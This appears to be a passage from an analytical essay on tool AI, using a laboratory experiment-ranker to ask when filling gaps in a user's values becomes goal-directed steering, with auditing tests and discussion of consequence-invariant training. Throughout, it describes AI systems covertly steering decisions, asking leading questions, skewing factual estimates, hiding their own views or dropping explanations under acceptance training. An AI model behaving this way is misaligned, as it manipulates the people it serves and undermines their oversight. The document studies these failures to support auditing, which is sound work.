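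Passing the second-place check is weaker evidence than failing it. Betley and colleagues say of their own tests that a model that shows no bias may not prefer either outcome. A ranker might ignore the difference between A and B but steer when the stakes are higher. It might also disbelieve the sentence about the technicians or recognise the check. An auditor should therefore try several pairs of tests, including some where a wrong choice would matter a lot.

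### Five rankers

The table applies three of the tests to five rankers. The last column assumes the record includes some rounds in which the technicians ran the second item.

| Ranker | Does it have a preference of its own? | Does it adapt to what its output will do? | Does a goal explain its record better than a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility | No, it uses the head's | No | No |
| Threshold report | No | No | No |
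| One-off Bayesian inference of w | No, if its starting probabilities are about her | No | No |
| Chosen questions | Yes, for useful answers | Yes for questions, no for the ranking | Depends on the observer |
| Language model's built-in default | Probably | Depends on the model | Depends on the check |

The *fixed-utility ranker* calculates its ranking from the head's list. It considers the consequences of each test but not the consequences of printing the ranking, so it keeps the same order when the technicians change their routine. If the programmer responds to the new routine by rewriting the program to put the best test second, it is the programmer who adapts, not the ranker.

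A *threshold report*, such as the earlier one about 0.08 units per animal, has no top item to swap, so the check needs a small change. The auditor could tell the ranker that the head will misread the report, running B below the threshold and A above it. A ranker that steers might then report a false threshold, while one that reports values will still report 0.08. This test assumes an honest calculation, because a ranker that deliberately left a relevant outcome out of the report could steer without changing the threshold.

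The *one-off Bayesian ranker* is the one-shot ranker from the previous section, and its calculation includes nothing about what the technicians will do with the printout. Its weak point is the starting probabilities. They are beliefs if they describe how often people like her object to using animals. But if an engineer chose them to make animal tests less common, the ranker has the engineer's preference built in and will still pass the second-place check.

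A ranker that *chooses its questions* is goal-directed in a limited way. It asks about animals because the answer is likely to improve the later decision. If the auditor tells it that the head gets such questions wrong 40% of the time, the answer would no longer help, so the ranker will ask about something else. It is adapting to the expected effect of its own action, though its final ranking can still be an honest report. An auditor who knows the formula for picking questions can say the ranker is following a rule, but to one who sees only the questions, a goal will be the simpler explanation, so the last column depends on the observer.

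Under the second-place routine, asking about w lowers the average value of the test that gets run. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. If the ranker asks nothing, it puts B first, the technicians run A, and the average value is 12 units. If it asks and then ranks honestly, the technicians run B when she doesn't mind using animals and A when she does, and the average is only 10.4. A ranker that plans around the test the laboratory actually runs would therefore stop asking. A ranker with a fixed formula like that of Lin and colleagues, which assumes that people will take the better option, would keep asking and do harm, because it adapts to her answers but not to what the technicians do with its ranking.

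A *language model's built-in default*, such as valuing an animal at 0.13 units for every laboratory, is the hardest case. If no evidence about the head supports that number, the default breaks the symmetry between outcomes in the way Fornasiere and colleagues describe. But if the model learned from its training text that people who run laboratories tend to value animals at about 0.13, the number is a belief about people like her. Whether the model also adjusts its output so that a particular test gets run is a separate question, and the giraffe results suggest the answer will differ between models.

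### Predicting her values or adding others

A ranker can use its own values without steering, and it can also steer towards values that are entirely the head's. To test for these separately, suppose the head tells the ranker that an animal is worth 0.05 units. A is then worth 14 by her values and should come first. A ranker that still uses 0.13 will prefer B. The auditor runs the second-place check and notes which test the ranker lists first each time.

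| First on the list when the technicians run the first item | First on the list when they run the second | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | It reports by her values |
| A | B | It steers towards the test she would prefer |
| B | B | It reports by its own values |
| B | A | It steers towards the test it prefers |

The second-place check alone treats the second and fourth rows alike, even though it matters in a laboratory whether a ranker steers for her or against her. The third row is easy to miss because the ranker passes the check while ignoring what she said. Capable models may not often ignore what they are told. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, reports that clinicians could not easily anticipate a model's default priorities, but that capable models generally followed the priorities they were given.

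When the person hasn't given a value, the auditor can vary the person instead of the value. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 220 questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to cancel student debt. The researchers made each of six models pick a side, then asked it for advice on behalf of users who leaned each way. They scored every reply from −4 to +4 by how strongly it backed the model's own side. For each pair of replies to users with opposite leanings, the average score measures the influence of the model's position, and half the difference between the scores measures the influence of the user's.

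All six models could argue for either side on request, with almost no trace of their own position. When a user asked for help thinking through a public policy question, three models mostly followed the user, two usually reached no verdict, and one moved towards its own view. Across all topics, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% when it agreed. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model didn't disclose its own view.

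The same arithmetic works for w. Suppose an auditor gives the ranker the records of two people, one whose past choices imply w = 0 and one whose choices imply w = 0.2. A good predictor will return values close to these. If the ranker returns 0.13 for both, it isn't using the records. If it returns 0.09 and 0.17, its estimates do depend on the records, but their average of 0.13 suggests that something is also pulling both towards a value that neither person holds.

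That pull may not be a preference, since moving an estimate towards what most people think is sensible when there is little evidence about the person. One test is to ask the model to predict the number the person will write down and seal in an envelope, when no ranking depends on the answer. If it predicts 0.05 but uses 0.13 in the ranking, it isn't ranking by its own prediction.

These values can also affect how a model breaks ties. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often chose the activities they had stated a preference for, but mostly presented the choice as random. A laboratory that leaves A and B unranked and asks a language model to break the tie might therefore get the model's preference instead of a random choice.

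### Inferring a weight or choosing a question

A ranker can affect the evidence about w when it chooses a question, but not when it infers w from a list that the head wrote last year. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes honestly predicting what people will do from making predictions in order to influence what happens. The kind of predictor it proposes would treat the fact that the head said she dislikes using animals as evidence to explain, not as an aim to adopt.

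Such a system wouldn't seek more evidence either. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their Scientist AI would average over both and have no drive to seek an experiment that could decide between them. A ranker built the same way would report that w might be 0 or 0.2 and wouldn't try to find out which, even if one short question would settle it.

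But a ranker can choose a question without steering the answer. It might ask about animals because the head's answer would be informative either way. Or it might use a leading question because that makes one answer more likely, like the face-value ranker that asked whether a few mice should hold up a new drug. To tell these motives apart, an auditor can change how easily the head is led. If a leading question no longer affected her, it would reveal as much as a neutral one, and the face-value ranker would have no reason to prefer it. A ranker that uses leading questions only with people who are swayed by them is adapting to their weakness.

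This can happen even when nobody has programmed a ranker to influence people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation systems safer by having them aim for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. If the model comes from data about how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how recommendations sway people will change the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though it never aims for a real click. A ranker that chooses its questions using a model of how the head replies could have the same problem.

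One remedy is to list questions alongside the tests. The question about animals would appear with its value of 1.6 units, and a person would decide whether to ask it. Bengio and colleagues propose something like this for systems that need to gather information. They would put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, or leave it to people, so that the predictor never acts. The head would still need to check the wording, since a leading question may appear with a higher value than a neutral one.

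### The case that filling a gap is pursuing a goal

Suppose the evidence allows any value of w from 0 to 0.2. If the ranker picks 0.13, the laboratory runs Test B, but if it picks 0.05, the laboratory runs Test A and uses forty animals. Whoever picks w therefore decides what happens to the animals. If the head had picked it, everyone would call the result her choice, so it seems odd to call it arithmetic when the ranker picks it.

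Careful inference doesn't entirely avoid this, because the calculation still depends on a choice that the facts don't determine. If w is either 0 or 0.2, the ranker puts B first when it gives 0.2 a probability above 40%. Without further evidence, it will therefore put B first if it starts at 45% but not if it starts at 35%. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of her behaviour wouldn't determine her values without some assumption about her mistakes.

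The argument is stronger for a language model that thousands of laboratories use. If the model assigns animals a value of 0.13 everywhere, it will move many of those laboratories away from animal tests. From outside, this looks very much like the effect of a system whose goal is to reduce animal testing.

This shows that filling a gap affects what happens and that somebody should take responsibility for the number, but not that the ranker chose the number *because of* its effect. If someone mistypes the price of Test A as 24 units instead of 20, A's value falls to 12 and the laboratory runs B. The typing error affects what happens to the animals just as the choice of 0.13 did, but nobody would say that the error had a goal.

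### The case that it is only a belief

An estimate of what someone wants is a belief about that person, and using a belief doesn't turn it into a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot can learn that someone wants coffee without wanting any itself. Similarly, a ranker can estimate that the head values an animal at 0.13 units without valuing animals itself.

The difference appears when the estimate is wrong. If she says the right figure is 0.05, a ranker that was estimating her values will accept the correction and put A first. A system with the goal of protecting animals would have a reason to resist the correction, perhaps by questioning whether she meant it or by asking again in a more leading way.

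Filling gaps also can't be what makes a system goal-directed, because each can occur without the other. A self-driving laboratory with a complete list of values pursues the outcomes on that list, though it has no gaps to fill. A one-off ranker fills a gap, but it isn't pursuing an outcome, since it would print the same ranking even if the technicians were going to ignore it.

This argument is convincing when the ranker infers the missing values from evidence about the head. It is less convincing when the ranker uses a default that doesn't respond to such evidence, because a belief about her should change when she corrects it. The argument also shows only that the estimate is not itself a goal. In an assistance game, the machine's estimate of w is also a belief, but the machine is goal-directed because it uses that estimate to choose actions that raise her reward. The goal comes from choosing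 outputs for their effects, so the machine would have it even if she had written down every value.

A language model's preference might matter even if it began as a harmless habit. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't write better when they preferred the outcome. The tasks were different, and neither involved ranking experiments, so it is too early to assume that the value a model places on animals is only a number in a calculation.

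### If goal-directedness depends on the frame

All of these tests may be looking for something that isn't there to find. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices made by the person describing it. They identify four:

- where the boundary of the system lies
- what counts as the source of its actions
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
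- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Together these make up a *reference frame*. Abel and colleagues argue that each choice is arbitrary, meaning that nothing about the system itself settles it. The choice about goals is the most troublesome, because any system with outputs can be described as having a goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so.

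Kenton and colleagues concede part of this. What their method labels a decision depends on which variables the auditor includes in the model. If the auditor omits a real decision, the method will label the variables that decision directly affects as decisions instead. Suppose the head rewrites her list whenever the technicians change their routine. An auditor who leaves her out of the model will see the ranking adapt and may conclude that the ranker is steering. In assistance games, the method also treats the human and the robot as a single agent because they share a reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake to fix in later work.

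Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in the maze may fit all three. A ranker that avoids Test A could likewise be protecting mice, protecting all animals or choosing whatever sounds humane. They also argue that measurement becomes intractable when two agents influence each other, since each has to model what the other thinks of it. A ranker that learns from the head while she learns how to use it is close to this situation. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

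They and Abel and colleagues are probably right that no test can show that a ranker is goal-directed in every frame, but the second-place check only has to show whether the list changes when the technicians change their routine. Two auditors who disagree about whether to call a swap goal-directed can still agree that it happened, and that the laboratory can't treat that ranker's list as a plain report of values. The check doesn't identify exactly what the ranker is after, but the head can see that it has changed its answer to get B run without knowing whether it favours mice in particular.

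Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. A laboratory can reasonably start from what people rely on. If the head relies on the order of the list, the auditor can treat the program as the system, the printed list as its action and a swap as adaptation. The auditor can write this down before running the check so that nobody can adjust the frame to suit the result.

Drawing the boundary around the program alone can still hide goal-directedness that comes from retraining. Suppose a company retrains its ranker every month, rewarding it according to how pleased the head was with the test the technicians ran. The program might pass the check on any given day because its weights are fixed. But if the technicians ran the second item for several months, retraining would gradually move her preferred test into second place, so the program and its retraining together would fail. A head who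 plans to use the ranker for years needs to know both results.

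## Which safety claims for tool AI survive gap-filling

The case for tool AI combines several safety claims, and filling gaps weakens some of them much more than others. Karnofsky's 2012 argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, makes four:

- The system has no drive of its own. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.
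- Its errors are honest misreadings. It may misinterpret a question and put the wrong option first, but it has no reason to trick anyone.
- People can see its reasoning, and they make the decision.
- It can't act on its conclusions.

A laboratory that uses an experiment ranker relies on all four safety claims. In the running example, Test A is worth 16 − 40w units and Test B is worth 12.8 units, where w is the worth of an animal. The head's list has no entry for animals.

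### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a short program. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky had criticised, listed four parts of the program that the sketch did not explain: a model of the world, a planner that finds good options without trying them all, a way to explain the answer, and an understanding of what the user values. Gap-filling happens in the last of these.

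A tool AI's answers can be hard to explain. The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves by searching billions of sequences, so a full explanation of one move would be too long to read. Users might therefore tell a tool AI to prefer plans they can understand, but it would then be choosing what to show them by its effect on them. Yudkowsky borrows a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, the patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. If reports are scored by how good their outcomes are instead of how accurate they are, a false report might score best.

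This argument is strong against a machine that picks its explanation from everything it could say, but weak against a ranker that prints "Test A: 16 − 40w" from a fixed template, because nobody and nothing picked that line for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky was also writing about machines that plan better than any human, not programs that score three tests. But many laboratories would let a language model write the explanation, and then the argument's strength depends on what the model's training rewarded.

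An early commenter on Karnofsky's essay saw a problem that arises even before the tool explains anything. A tool is supposed to summarise the likely results of each option, but these are countless, and a useful summary includes only the ones people care about. The commenter concluded that a general AI able to pick those out would already contain a solution to the whole alignment problem.

The shared microscope from the earlier example fits this objection well, but the objection's conclusion is too strong for a narrow ranker. Such a ranker only needs to understand enough of what people care about to catch the few things that could change the order of three tests, and it can list every outcome it modelled instead of choosing among them. If it misses something, the laboratory runs a worse test. The objection becomes stronger as the number of candidate experiments grows, because a complete list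 of outcomes for ten thousand experiments would be too long to use.

### Drives and misreadings

Karnofsky limited the claim about drives to AIs in which programmers can separate the step that calculates from the step that acts. A ranker that stores w as a number easily meets this condition, because its code scores the tests and then prints them, and an engineer can inspect or replace either part. A language model has no such division, since the same network estimates w, compares the tests and writes the reasons.

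The claim that a ranker has no aim holds if the ranker reports a threshold or infers w once from the head's list, because neither method responds to what the printout will cause. A ranker that chooses its questions does have a narrow aim, to get useful answers. If a language model's built-in default fills the gap, an auditor has to test the claim instead of assuming it.

The claim about honest misreadings needs more care, because an honest error can still lean one way. If a ranker infers w = 0.1 for a laboratory head whose real value is 0.05, it has misread her in Karnofsky's sense. She can correct it, and the next laboratory's ranker may err in the other direction, whereas a default errs in the same direction everywhere. Suppose a thousand laboratories face the choice between A and B, and their heads' values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. About 400 of the heads value an animal at less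 than 0.08 and should run A. If a model always assumes 0.13, their laboratories all run B instead and lose 1.6 units each on average. Together they use 16,000 fewer animals than their heads would have chosen.

Letting an AI choose its questions can cause worse problems than this. The face-value ranker described earlier had a reason to prefer a leading question, even though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. A tool of the kind Karnofsky describes would not have that reason.

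### What people see, and whether they look

Gap-filling most weakens the claim that people see the reasoning and decide. If the ranker prints w = 0.1, the head can see that it has subtracted four units from Test A, and she can object. But if a language model uses a value without printing it, she approves the ranking without seeing the judgement behind it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it. It also repeats Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters to people, or present an option in the most attractive light. In the earlier example, a ranker that gave animals no weight put Test D first, which lost the head 13.8 units. If she catches nine such errors in ten, she loses about 1.4 units on average. If she catches one in ten, she loses about 12.4. The printout is the same in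 both cases, so the protection comes entirely from her checking.

Gwern expects human checking to become worthless eventually, and cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first the people chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The comparison works for facts but less well for values. A program can become better than the head at predicting whether a compound works, and then her corrections will do harm. She might be confused about her own values, or change her mind, but on a gap like w her correction is normally the best evidence available. This is a reason to direct more of her limited attention to the filled values and less to the arithmetic. It doesn't settle how much her approval is worth in general, and Yudkowsky admitted he had not made much progress in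 saying precisely what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions.

### The pressure to let the ranker act

The claim that the system can't act is true of any ranker that only prints its output, including one that reports gaps in the utility or infers the missing values from old records. Asking a question is a small action, and printing a ranking is in practice a larger one if technicians always follow it.

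Gap-filling also indirectly makes it easier to leave people out of decisions. A ranker that does not guess w has to stop at "A or B, depending on animals", which is inconvenient but means that a person has to decide. A ranker that fills every gap never has to stop, so it is much easier to connect to the laboratory's robots.

Gwern gives two reasons why tools will tend to become agents. One is that people are slow. If a human step takes up half the time of a process, no improvement to the machine can more than double the speed of the whole process. Suppose the head takes an hour to approve each test. Removing her approval saves less than 1% of the time if the test takes a week, but makes each round seven times as fast if the test is a ten-minute simulation. The pressure to remove people should therefore be much stronger in machine-learning research than in a laboratory that waits weeks for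 results from mice.

The other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. A system can learn more from less data if it chooses the data itself, and Gwern lists optimal experiment design as one way to do this. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should at least match any tool.

Karnofsky had already answered part of this by saying that a tool takes its data as fixed but can report what further data would help and why. An experiment ranker does roughly this. When people run the tests it recommends and return the results, the laboratory gets most of the benefit of well-chosen data, with a delay. Karnofsky would also have let people skip particular review steps once experience showed that the steps worked as intended. That is reasonable for predictions, which can be checked against results, but riskier for w, because no experimental result will show that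 the ranker had the wrong value for an animal.

Karnofsky thought security measures were needed against people who would build agents anyway to gain an advantage, and he doubted that those people would slow down to use anyone's theory of safe goals. He and Gwern can both be right. Gwern predicts what laboratories will be tempted to buy, and self-driving laboratories suggest that the temptation is real, but it doesn't make a ranker that only prints its rankings any more dangerous.

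### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The Scientist AI, which LawZero is building, is the most developed current version of the tool idea. LawZero calls its predictor "disinterested", meaning that its training gives it no incentive to influence what happens after it answers. Karnofsky inferred from the way ordinary software works that a tool AI would lack a drive, while LawZero wants to ensure this through training.

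*Consequence invariance* is supposed to do this. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects, actual or predicted, of people using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalise it for giving the wrong probability that a bridge will collapse, but not for giving an answer that leads to a collapse.

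The formal version imagines reshuffling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Let σ be such a reshuffling, Qₜ the predictor after t steps of training, and σQₜ the predictor that answers each question as Qₜ would answer its reshuffled version. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

P(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = P(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

In words, training can't favour one predictor over another when they differ only in which of two equally likely futures they lean towards.

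Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor outputs a probability of a step to the right, and within limits the actual probability matches its output. A predictor could use this to steer the number to +5, by outputting a high probability whenever the number is below 5 and a low one whenever it is above. Swapping left and right leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pulls towards +5 on one side must pull equally towards −5 on the other. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer it to zero, which the swap leaves in place, so the protection depends on which symmetries exist.

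The design also strictly separates prediction from decision-making. The predictor only estimates probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the *scaffold*, decides what to ask and what to release, and its choices must follow explicit rules that people have audited. One rule, a guardrail, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too far above what it would be with no answer. The scaffold may pursue goals, which may make the whole system an agent, but people can read those goals in the code.

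### What the 2026 theorem proves

The worry behind the theorem is that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even though nothing rewards one. "Dangerous" here means that using the predictor behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a named harm by more than a set limit. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose we sort randomly initialised predictors into groups with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at any point in training.

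The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the groups. The result depends almost entirely on the arguments that R and C are small. R should be small because a serious harm would require many safety judgements to be wrong in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 crucial moments for each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors often have a common cause, so the figure only shows how quickly such shares can shrink. C should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring the dangerous predictors.

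Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The safety argument also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe enough. That assumption could fail, because many individually harmless answers could add up to something harmful.

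The paper leaves out several other problems:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who misuse an honest predictor
- data that somebody has rigged to produce a particular effect
- several predictors that interact
- agents that people build around the predictor

It also takes the definition of harm as given. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, which is close to what the early commenter said about side effects. They add that the definition needn't be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not what the predictor learns.

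*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. That seems right, particularly because the work is unfinished. *AI Safety* sets requirements for converting raw text into attributed records but gives no complete method for doing so, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to some of the counterfactual questions used in training is an open problem.

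The theorem offers the laboratory limited assurance. If the predictor overestimates w by mistake and the head loses 1.2 units, the theorem does not cover the loss, because it comes from a single small error. A predictor that skewed its estimates in thousands of laboratories to end animal testing would be closer to the coordinated pattern that the theorem covers, but only if somebody had named that outcome as a harm.

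### Where gap-filling would sit in this design

The predictor couldn't assess the sentence "an animal is worth 0.1 units", because the design accepts only statements that are true or false. "Red is the best color" has the same problem, which can be fixed by restating it as a claim about a person's preference for red. The laboratory could instead ask whether the head would choose Test B over Test A if she knew that A uses forty animals. The predictor would answer with a probability, using her list as a record of what she wrote on a certain date. This is one-off inference, so the safety claims that hold for one-off inference also hold here. Somebody still has to choose the condition, such as "if she knew" or "if she had slept on it".

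Everything else would go in the scaffold, including the rules for combining that probability with the scores and for deciding when to ask her. An auditor could read those rules, which is an advantage over a language model. But the theorem doesn't cover this kind of system built around the predictor.

Restrictions on public access might also prevent gap-filling. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the Scientist AI might need only two restrictions, one of which is that users can't ask how agents will behave. The head is an agent, so a laboratory with public access could ask how likely Test B is to be right but would have to supply w itself, which might not be a bad arrangement.

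A harder problem arises if the head has no settled value and would adopt whatever figure the ranker announced. Then 0.05 and 0.13 would both be accurate predictions, so accuracy can't decide between them, even though 0.05 leads to Test A and 0.13 to Test B. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the scaffold, which might pick the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits least about the future. In a laboratory, it is simpler to ask her before announcing anything.

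LawZero's researchers have also described the choice of experiments in two ways that aren't obviously consistent. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed the experiment generator described earlier. In 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the Scientist AI has no desire for understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data, and that users have no way to give it one.

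The two statements are compatible if the later one is about the predictor and the earlier one is about a separate component. The safety paper suggests this reading. It lets the scaffold gather information through searches and databases, and says that any learned component that picks the searches should succeed by making the predictor more accurate on its current data, not by achieving effects in the world. But an experiment produces data that don't exist yet, so it doesn't fit easily under that rule. Ranking experiments is therefore left to explicit code or to people. A laboratory that calls its ranker a Scientist AI can't assume that the 2026 guarantees apply to the component that ranks experiments.

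### Training on acceptance

A company might train its ranker on whether laboratories run the test it ranks first. This sounds reasonable because people should accept good advice more often than bad.

Suppose a head values an animal at 0.05 units. Test A is worth 14 units to her and test B is worth 12.8. She accepts B 90% of the time when it is ranked first, because it is familiar, but she accepts A only 60% of the time. When she rejects a recommendation, she runs the other test.

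| What the ranker fills in | First on the list | How often she accepts | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.05, her real value | Test A | 60% | 13.52 |
| w = 0.1 | Test B | 90% | 12.92 |

Training on acceptance will push the filled value above 0.08, although this makes her worse off. The ranker then prints a correct sum, 16 − 40 × 0.1 = 12, and puts B first. It may also pass the second-place check, because the finished program doesn't respond to what the technicians do; training has already built that response into w.

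This breaks consequence invariance. Suppose the head's values and past records stay the same, but she is used to animal studies and accepts A more readily than B. The same training would now push w below 0.08, even though the only change is in what happens after the ranker prints its list. The estimate of w therefore depends partly on its own effects. If the ranker keeps learning this way while in use, its learning is also riggable, because its rankings shape the answers it learns from.

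Training on acceptance can also change the explanation. If heads accept 70% of rankings that include a line about animals and 90% of rankings that don't, training will tend to remove the line. The ranker then loses the feature that let people see its reasoning, even though no engineer decided to hide anything.

A company would also break Bengio and colleagues' rule if it trained its ranker on the reactions of simulated laboratory heads, because the rule covers predicted consequences as well as actual ones. An engineer would break it by training ten rankers without user feedback and then releasing the one whose advice laboratories accepted most often.

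Training on whether the advice worked out well seems safer because it rewards results instead of persuasion, but it depends on how the results are scored. If the company scores them with the head's list, which accidentally gives animals zero weight, Test A earns 16 units on average and B earns 12.8. The ranker will then learn to act as if w were zero, even if it started with a good estimate.

If the company instead counts visible failures, a test that always came back negative would have a perfect record, because a laboratory never finds out whether a compound it dropped would have worked. But a laboratory that followed this test would give up the 4 units it could expect from developing the compound untested.

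A ranker needs to learn from results to be of much use, and consequence invariance allows this. The laboratory can record what happened and add it to the data for a later version, which training then scores on how well it explains a fixed set of records. The record should include what the head saw before she chose, because her choice of Test B is much weaker evidence that she minds using animals if the ranker had put that test first.

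The hard case already arises with language models, because developers commonly train them on human feedback. Bengio and colleagues argue that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise lists as an advantage that its predictor would not be under pressure to tell users what they want to hear. That predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model. A laboratory that builds its ranker on an ordinary model has therefore broken the condition before ranking any experiments. It is unclear how much this distorts w, since the people who gave the feedback were mostly not deciding which toxicity test to run.

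### Conditions an auditor can require

An auditor can't make a language model consequence-invariant, but can insist on five conditions that recover much of what the tool argument promised. The first three concern what the ranker prints. For Tests A and B, the printout could look like this:

| | Test A | Test B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 100% | 80% | Past trials |
| Animals used | 40 | 0 | Protocol |
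| Score from the list alone | 16 | 12.8 | Calculation |
| Value per animal | 0.1 | 0.1 | **Filled in by the ranker; please edit** |
| Score with the filled value | 12 | 12.8 | Calculation |

If the ranker shows every filled value and lets the head change it, she can again see the reasoning and overrule it, and a hidden default becomes an ordinary misreading that she can correct. But a ranker with thirty gaps would print thirty values and she would soon stop reading them, so it should show only those that could change the top of the list. For the most important gaps, she should still write down her own figure before seeing the ranker's.

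The ranker should print the order with and without the values it filled in. A leads on the list alone, and B leads once the ranker fills in 0.1, so comparing the two orders shows that the guess decided the ranking. Leaving the value out counts animals as zero, so the printout should also state that the order changes at 0.08. The laboratory loses the convenience of a single answer, and an automated laboratory may have to stop and wait for a person.

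*Estimates of w should be kept apart from estimates of fact*, because otherwise a preference can be built into a prediction unnoticed. A ranker that favoured B could leave animals at zero and raise B's accuracy from 80% to 85%. B would then score 16.6, ahead of A's 16, and the printout would contain no filled value. The models that shifted their estimates of giraffe spots to help a good cause did something similar. Such distortion is much harder if separate programs estimate the facts and the values, and the one that estimates facts has no information about who prefers what. The laboratory can also check a factual estimate against new trials, though it would need several hundred to tell 80% from 85% reliably.

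This separation loses some context. For example, the head's rule about using animals only as a last resort depends on how accurate the other tests are. People would need to decide which facts may pass from one program to the other.

*Asking neutral questions* protects the evidence about w. Since people can disagree about which wording is neutral, the ranker can present the choice in both directions, perhaps on different days. It might ask whether she would give up 3.2 units to spare forty animals, and later whether she would use forty animals to gain 3.2 units. If she says yes to both, she probably has no settled value, and the ranker shouldn't treat either answer as settled. Asking twice doubles the number of interruptions. Somebody must also approve the wording in advance, which is awkward when a new test raises an unforeseen question.

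*The developer doesn't train on acceptance or use it to choose between versions.* Otherwise, a ranker could learn to steer people without anyone intending it. This condition is the hardest to verify. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from outside behaviour, so an auditor needs the training records, including the reasons for releasing one version and not another. A laboratory that buys its model may have to rely on the supplier's assurance.

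Training without acceptance data is probably also the most expensive condition to meet. The data are plentiful and free, and a ranker can learn useful things from them, such as how long its reports should be. A company that gives them up will sell a less agreeable product, and a laboratory that compares rankers by how often its staff follow their advice will tend to buy a ranker trained on them.
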